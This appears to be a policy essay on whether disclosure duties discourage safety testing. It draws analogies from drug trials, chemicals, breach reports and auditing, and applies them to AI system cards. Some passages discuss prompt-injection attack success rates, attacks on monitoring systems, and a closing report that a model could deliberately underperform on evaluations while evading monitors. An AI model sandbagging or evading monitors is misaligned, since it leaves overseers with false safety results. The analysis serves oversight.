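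The published articles also became more accurate. The study found that the share whose conclusions agreed with the FDA reviewer's judgement rose from 84% to 97% after the law. Before the law, 91 of the 93 published trials were presented as positive, although the reviewers had considered only 80 of all 105 trials positive. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found similar improvements for neurological and psychiatric drugs.

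In the heart and diabetes study, the share of trials that reviewers judged positive rose from 76% to 91%. This could mean that companies stopped running trials they expected to fail once they could no longer hide the results. But the study can't settle whether companies tested less, because the drugs may have been better and because it covers only approved drugs, which leaves out the projects that companies abandoned.

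*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose their trial results. Several of its tests suggest that the companies wanted to keep knowledge from rivals. The companies had run the trials, so this is evidence of selective reporting rather than reduced testing. It suggests that frontier AI developers, who compete intensely, will probably disclose less than they could unless required to disclose more.

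### Chemicals that nobody tested

An American company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance and include any test data it has. It must also report any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. But under the rules in force in 2005, it generally didn't have to test the chemical first. These rules were close to those in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, where a duty to disclose without a duty to test leads companies not to test.

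The outcome appeared to match their prediction. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data and that most included no test data. The agency had to predict the chemicals' toxicity from molecules with similar structures. In one company's study of certain polymers, these predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth.

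However, GAO blamed the missing tests on their cost. Some tests took more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that wasn't sure anyone would buy its chemical had reason to avoid that expense even if the results would stay secret. The reporting duty may have made testing even less attractive, since a company that doesn't test can't discover a substantial risk it would have to report. But all the companies faced the same duty, so we can't tell from the 15% figure how much more they would have tested without it.

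Europe is a partial comparison because companies there submitted test data with their notifications. In 1993 the EPA and the European Union used those data to check the American predictions. Chemical companies could evidently produce the tests when regulators expected them. The lack of a testing duty is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap in America, though this doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the reporting duty.

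American companies also supplied some data without a legal order. Under a programme that began in 1998, they started to provide test data on about 2,800 chemicals they made or imported in large volumes, but they had not agreed to provide testing for 300 of the chemicals the programme originally identified. The duty to report a substantial risk clearly didn't stop companies from producing data when the government and environmental groups pressed them to, although some of the tests may have been old ones already on file.

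The EPA could also order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might have substantial exposure. By 2005, it had used this power for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. An AI regulator that also needed evidence of danger before it could demand a test would struggle to act against companies that had avoided collecting any.

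### Breach investigations without a written report

When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires specialists to find out how they got in. Lawyers often supervise this work, partly to make the findings harder for people suing the company to obtain. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 to learn how lawyers' supervision affects the investigations.

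None of the 23 lawyers said they always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

Many of the lawyers said recent court decisions, including a 2020 case involving the bank Capital One, had made them less confident that they could keep reports confidential, and they blamed those decisions for the change. One estimated that investigators produced a written report in about 75% of cases before the Capital One decision and in at most 25% after it. This supports the view that legal risk was the cause, but the figures are one lawyer's recollection rather than a count of cases.

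The reports that remain are also selective. Investigators were more likely to write one if the company had been well protected, and unlikely to write one if its security had been extremely poor. Lawyers asked for changes to the wording and often removed recommendations. One explained that a client might receive nine recommendations, follow three, and then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. The report would then help anyone suing the company.

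These companies kept fewer records but still investigated, which is better than not looking because someone at the company learns what went wrong. But that knowledge can be lost when staff leave, and insurers and regulators may never get it. Several investigators also thought the lack of a written report made it harder to repair the damage properly.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also recruited many of their lawyers through firms that work closely with insurers, and lawyers who worked mainly on breaches were particularly likely to oppose written reports. The results may therefore not hold for all lawyers, but the interviews cover a large part of this specialised business, including 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers.

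An AI developer could easily copy this approach. SB 53's duty to keep unredacted text doesn't help if an engineer reports a test result only in a meeting. Both lawsuits and the duty to publish would create this risk. If other companies conclude from California's case against OpenAI that internal documents are a legal risk, their lawyers may start telling evaluators to brief them by phone.

### Environmental audits

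Environmental regulators have tried to reduce this fear. Under a policy dating from 1995, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. The company may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. Some states have gone further, with laws that keep audit reports out of court or protect companies from penalties for violations they report themselves.

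The policy is based on the assumption that companies will audit more if the findings are less likely to hurt them. That is plausible, but the number of violations they report is a poor way to check it. The number could rise because companies are auditing more, breaking more rules, or reporting violations they already knew about. A company that audits every plant and finds nothing wouldn't appear in the figures. To measure the effect on auditing, researchers would need to know how often companies audited before and after they got the protection, including companies that reported nothing.

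### What AI developers publish

The evidence on AI has a similar gap, because outsiders can count the documents companies publish but not the tests they run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much developers disclose, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but gave limited information about their methods and about whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. Because the index measures disclosure, the lower score doesn't show that companies tested less.

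Late and missing system cards are equally hard to interpret. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the initial release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Both companies deserved criticism for leaving users without the information at launch, but late publication does not prove that a company tested too little. A company may finish its tests before release and then spend weeks writing them up, or it may release the model first and test it afterwards. Readers could tell which happened if the card gave the date of each test.

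Both releases also came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can't show how a legal duty to publish affects testing. They mostly show that companies don't always follow a voluntary practice when in a hurry.

The growing length of Anthropic's system cards, however, is some evidence that companies don't test less when results are disclosed. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had about 120 pages, and the card for Mythos 5.1 had more than 200. A longer card doesn't necessarily describe more tests, and Anthropic dropped some older tests from the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, but a company trying to have less to disclose would be unlikely to write 80 more pages.

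Developers have also let outsiders look for problems more often. METR lists two reviews of developers' safety work from 2025 and eight reviews or evaluations from the first ten months or so of 2026. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR also had more money in 2026, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access voluntarily. They might still have cut back on their own tests at the same time.

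Bad press doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from looking for problems. It gave METR employee-level access in October, after hostile coverage of three break-ins by its models. But Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and may gain more from openness than its rivals. A company that cancelled tests in response to bad press would not have announced it, so public evidence could miss such cases.

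Developers may also have had little to fear from regulators until recently. The Belfer Center looked for official reactions to 211 adverse findings by outside evaluators and found records of policymakers taking up 40 of them, with only one case involving binding action. If bad findings rarely lead to new restrictions, the incentive to avoid them should be fairly weak. That could change quickly as states begin to enforce their new laws, so companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 is not a reliable guide to what they will do later.

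### What would show under-testing

The most useful data would be each developer's records of the tests it planned, ran and abandoned, with dates, model versions and elicitation budgets. Researchers could use these records to compare several models from before and after a duty to publish took effect. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests for dangerous abilities on its last model before the duty, averaging 300 staff hours each, and 12 on the next model, averaging 100 hours each. If it spent as much as before on programming tests, which help it sell the model, a general staff shortage would be unlikely to explain the drop.

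The researchers would also need to check whether the old tests had become too easy, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping some of its own. A developer whose tests are too easy should be replacing them with harder ones. Removing tests that its models were close to failing, without replacing them, would be much more suspicious.

The records would have to cover models that the company uses only internally. *Attaching requirements to model releases* notes that internal models could become far more capable than public ones, and suggests quarterly disclosures as an alternative to requirements at release. A study based only on system cards would miss any cuts in testing for the most capable models.

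A comparison group would help to separate the effect of SB 53 from everything else that changes in a year, but there are too few frontier developers to compare those just above the law's revenue threshold with those just below it. Drug researchers could study thousands of trials, while AI researchers may have a few dozen major releases by companies that differ in many other ways.

Interviews may therefore be the best evidence available for some time. Researchers could ask evaluation staff whether a lawyer or manager had ever discouraged a test because of what the company would have to publish, as Schwarcz and his colleagues asked about breach reports. An internal message proposing to skip a virology test for that reason would be stronger evidence, and a court case or whistleblower could reveal one. In the beef industry, outsiders learned why American Foodservice had stopped testing only because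 its food safety officer told a reporter.

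## Rewarding testing and checking published reports for gaps

A regulator that wants honest test results has to make developers better off testing than not testing. Six rules can help, though each has a drawback. Even with all six, published reports will have some gaps, many of which readers can find by asking five questions.

### Six rules and what they cost

The most direct rule is a minimum set of tests that every large developer must run. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so one that fears a virology result can leave virology out. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that every lab run all the tests that any lab runs, so the regulator wouldn't have to write a list. But a developer might then hesitate to invent a hard test, knowing it could never stop running that test. Any fixed list also goes out of date. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden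 in material such as a web page to hijack an AI agent) because recent models scored close to the maximum on them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the regulator doesn't replace such tests, companies can pass easy ones and claim to have done everything the law requires.

Rules could also require developers to register a test plan before they start testing. The plan would specify the tests, the model version, the minimum elicitation effort and the score that counts as dangerous. A company that registered ten tests could then not publish only the six with favorable results without others being able to notice. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to share more details of its safety, security and alignment tests in the system card, but that promise was too general to help anyone find a missing test. A detailed plan would reveal upcoming releases to rivals, so the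 developer should be able to file it confidentially with the regulator until release. The developer should also be free to change the plan when a test breaks or a newer version of the model arrives, as long as it dates and explains each change.

Publishing a list of the tests that were not run, with a reason for each, makes it harder for a developer to drop a test that its model was about to fail. No list can include every conceivable test, so it should cover the required tests, those in the registered plan and those the developer ran on its previous model. Publishing the list costs very little, and companies could start now without a law. The main danger is that the list shows attackers which weaknesses nobody has tested for, so the regulator could let developers keep a few entries private.

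Developers also need time to fix a fault before they publish the details. Otherwise, a company that finds a way past its own safeguards would have to reveal it to attackers immediately, which may discourage companies from looking. During the delay, however, customers go on using a faulty model without knowing. A limit of a month or two, with immediate notice to the regulator, would expose them for much less time than the twelve months American audit firms get to repair their quality controls. Someone must also check that the fix works. The Belfer Center study suggests formal procedures for verification and follow-up, inspired by those in industries such as food and transport.

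Limited legal protection for problems that companies find themselves would make them less afraid of test results ending up in court. The government could waive the punitive part of a fine if the developer promptly reports the problem and fixes it, as under the EPA's audit policy. Some careless companies would receive smaller fines than they deserve, and a few might present a problem they already knew about as new shortly before an inspection. A company should therefore lose the protection if the problem recurs, and victims should still be able to claim compensation.

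Finally, the regulator could fine developers that skip a required test. A developer might respond by running the test badly, so the regulator needs staff who can tell a serious attempt from a token one. The staff will sometimes misjudge and punish a company that had a good reason for falling short.

These rules work better together. In the earlier example of a product that may be dangerous, a company under a duty to publish earned 2 more by not testing. If the regulator catches one skipped test in ten, the fine must exceed 20 to make testing the better choice. If the company also expects to pay an extra 15 in damages for knowingly selling a dangerous product, it gains 5 by not testing, so the fine must exceed 50. Legal protection that removed the extra damages would return the threshold to 20. If a list of tests not run then raised the chance of detection to one in two, any fine above 4 would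 be enough. Requiring such a list may therefore do more good than raising the maximum penalty.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Several of these rules depend on an outsider reporting honestly, but the company being inspected often chooses and pays that outsider. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

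Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

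The researchers and the regulator put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based pay on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

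Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

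Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution independently. It can't show which change mattered most, since the plants got all of them together. Other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

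Paying AI evaluators from a common pool would be fairly easy to copy. California could charge every large developer a fee and pay auditors from the proceeds, instead of letting companies pay them directly as SB 813 does. But companies can also influence evaluators they don't pay. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, yet Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An unpaid evaluator also needs the company to invite it back.

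Random assignment is harder because few organisations can do this work, and each would need access to a developer's most valuable secrets. A regulator could keep a short list of vetted evaluators and draw one at random, perhaps letting the developer reject one evaluator. With only three or four on the list, developers might still work out which was lenient, but they couldn't be sure of getting it.

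Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a saved snapshot of a model stays the same, while a plant's emissions can change between visits. A second team could repeat one test in five on exactly the same model. However, that team might get a higher score just because it is better at elicitation. This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the first team was dishonest. A regulator that docked pay for every difference would encourage evaluators to copy one another's methods.

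An honest report was also a risk for the plants in Gujarat, since the regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity. The risk to AI developers has been much smaller, because outside evaluators' findings have rarely led to binding action. Better evaluators may therefore do more to inform the public than to change developers' behavior.

### Testing by competitors

Competitors also provide checks, and the public doesn't have to pay them. In 2002, after a competitor reputedly tipped them off, Dutch authorities halted sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, a toxic metal. Sony lost $110 million in revenue. Plambeck and Taylor argue that rivals tend to be efficient testers because they already have the equipment and know which parts are likely to fail. A regulator would have to test about 3,000 materials, at a cost of up to $200,000, to check one personal computer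 for six restricted substances, but it can confirm a specific tip cheaply.

In Plambeck and Taylor's model, each company decides how much to spend on meeting a standard and on testing its rivals, and the regulator blocks any product that it can show breaks the standard. Suppose rivals would catch 60% of violations if the regulator did no testing, and the regulator then starts running enough tests to catch 20% by itself. A rival's own test is now less likely to be the one that gets a competitor's product blocked, so rivals test less until the combined figure is 60% again, and the regulator has spent money without catching any more violations.

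If the regulator tests heavily enough, rivals stop testing. Further tests by the regulator then catch more violations, but they can also make a company try less hard to comply. When the regulator targets one company, competitors expect to face that company in the market less often, so they spend more on keeping their own products legal. The targeted company then faces stronger competition and has less to gain from complying.

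Regulators in the model can therefore sometimes do better by testing only to verify tips from rivals. This works best when there are a moderate number of competitors with strong brands and the standard benefits customers. Nobody tests low-quality products, so the companies that make them don't comply. If customers don't benefit from the standard, relying on rivals encourages more of these companies to enter the market.

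Prompt injection seems a good fit for this approach because it harms a developer's own customers and a rival can give the regulator a working attack. Biological weapons are a worse fit because most potential victims aren't customers. The regulator would also need the power to suspend a model or order a fix, since developers currently gain little by exposing a rival's weakness. It could concentrate its own tests on internal models, which competitors don't test, so its work wouldn't displace theirs.

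### Five questions for a reader

Readers of reports on biological and chemical tests can start with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories and includes "gold standard" examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing, and outsiders can use it to judge the finished report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 against the standard. The companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so a low mark would show poor reporting habits rather than disregard for the standard.

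STREAM's first version concentrates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, while Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons also depend heavily on red teaming. A report could also meet every criterion while clearly describing a weak test. These broader questions apply to any kind of safety evaluation:

1. **Which model did the company test?** Look for the snapshot, whether it was a helpful-only version, and whether the safeguards were on. They should be off in a test of what the model can do and on in a test of what users can get from it. One card may cover several versions, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.
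2. **How hard did the testers try?** Look for the number of attempts, the tools, the time and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Ask the same about outside evaluators. METR used five tasks and had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days.
3. **Which tests are missing?** Compare the report with the company's framework, its last system card and its rivals' cards. If it has registered a plan, start there.
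4. **What does each redaction hide?** A missing prompt or piece of code matters much less than a missing number on which the conclusion depends. Check for unmarked omissions too.
5. **Does the conclusion survive without the hidden material?** Write down the strongest claim that the remaining evidence supports. If the company claims more than that, you are taking the difference on trust.

The last question is most useful for Anthropic's claim about automated research in the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing produced consistent findings. Readers can't check the measures Anthropic keeps private, so they may rely on the external testing. But METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not intend it to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Without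 the private measures, a reader can conclude that Opus 5.5 is roughly as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, but not that Anthropic is below its threshold.

Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 doesn't cross the CB-2 biological threshold partly because it shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. A reader therefore has to go back to the Mythos 5.1 card, where Anthropic conceded that these weaknesses might be worse in the helpful-only version its experts had used than in the finished model. If so, the finished model may have been closer to the threshold than it looked, and the same doubt applies to Opus 5.5.

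### Prompt injection in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Prompt injection is a good basis for comparison because both companies mention it in the summaries at the front of their cards. OpenAI also published its summary separately as *Safety overview* (2026). The table applies the five questions to those summaries and adds details from the prompt injection section of OpenAI's card. The rest of a card may answer a question that its summary doesn't, so a reader should check it before accusing a company of hiding something.

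| Question | Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's summary and section for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production | Astra, though the summary doesn't mention whether safeguards were on |
| How hard did the testers try? | No details of the attacks | Automated attacks from a system called GPT-Red, and further tests with an outside company, Gray Swan |
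| Which tests are missing? | Unclear, since the claim covers only the tests Anthropic reports | Two older tests, dropped as saturated |
| What do the redactions hide? | No marked redactions in the claim | No marked redactions in the claim |
| What conclusion survives? | Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on the reported tests, but has a weakness | Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests |

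Anthropic says Opus 5.5 did similarly or better "on every prompt injection evaluation we report". The words "we report" may just be careful drafting, but Anthropic could have run a test and not reported it. A registered plan would settle this, but a list of tests not run wouldn't, because it would leave out any test the company had run.

Anthropic also admits in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The opening of the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 and doesn't mention this weakness. The card is therefore more useful than the post's opening to a business deciding whether to let the model read email from strangers.

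OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are in outside material, up from 96.23%. That means it failed about 18 times less often. But if every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 330 tries, which a program could easily make. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's other safeguards might stop some of them.

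The figures may also overstate how well Astra resists attacks, because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train that resistance and to test it. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Its description of the internal prompt injection tests mentions no such precaution, so the Gray Swan results deserve more weight. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that this test is now saturated too, so it probably won't reveal much about the next model.

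Readers should be careful when comparing Astra with older cards, because OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Its change log also shows that it corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI was right to publish the correction, and anyone who quotes a score should note the date of the card.

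Both companies measure progress against their own earlier models, which shows whether a model has improved. A customer also needs to know how often an attack succeeds against the full product with its safeguards on, which neither summary reports.

OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. If a model did this on its own, a report on any dangerous ability could answer all five questions well and still give a score that was far too low.
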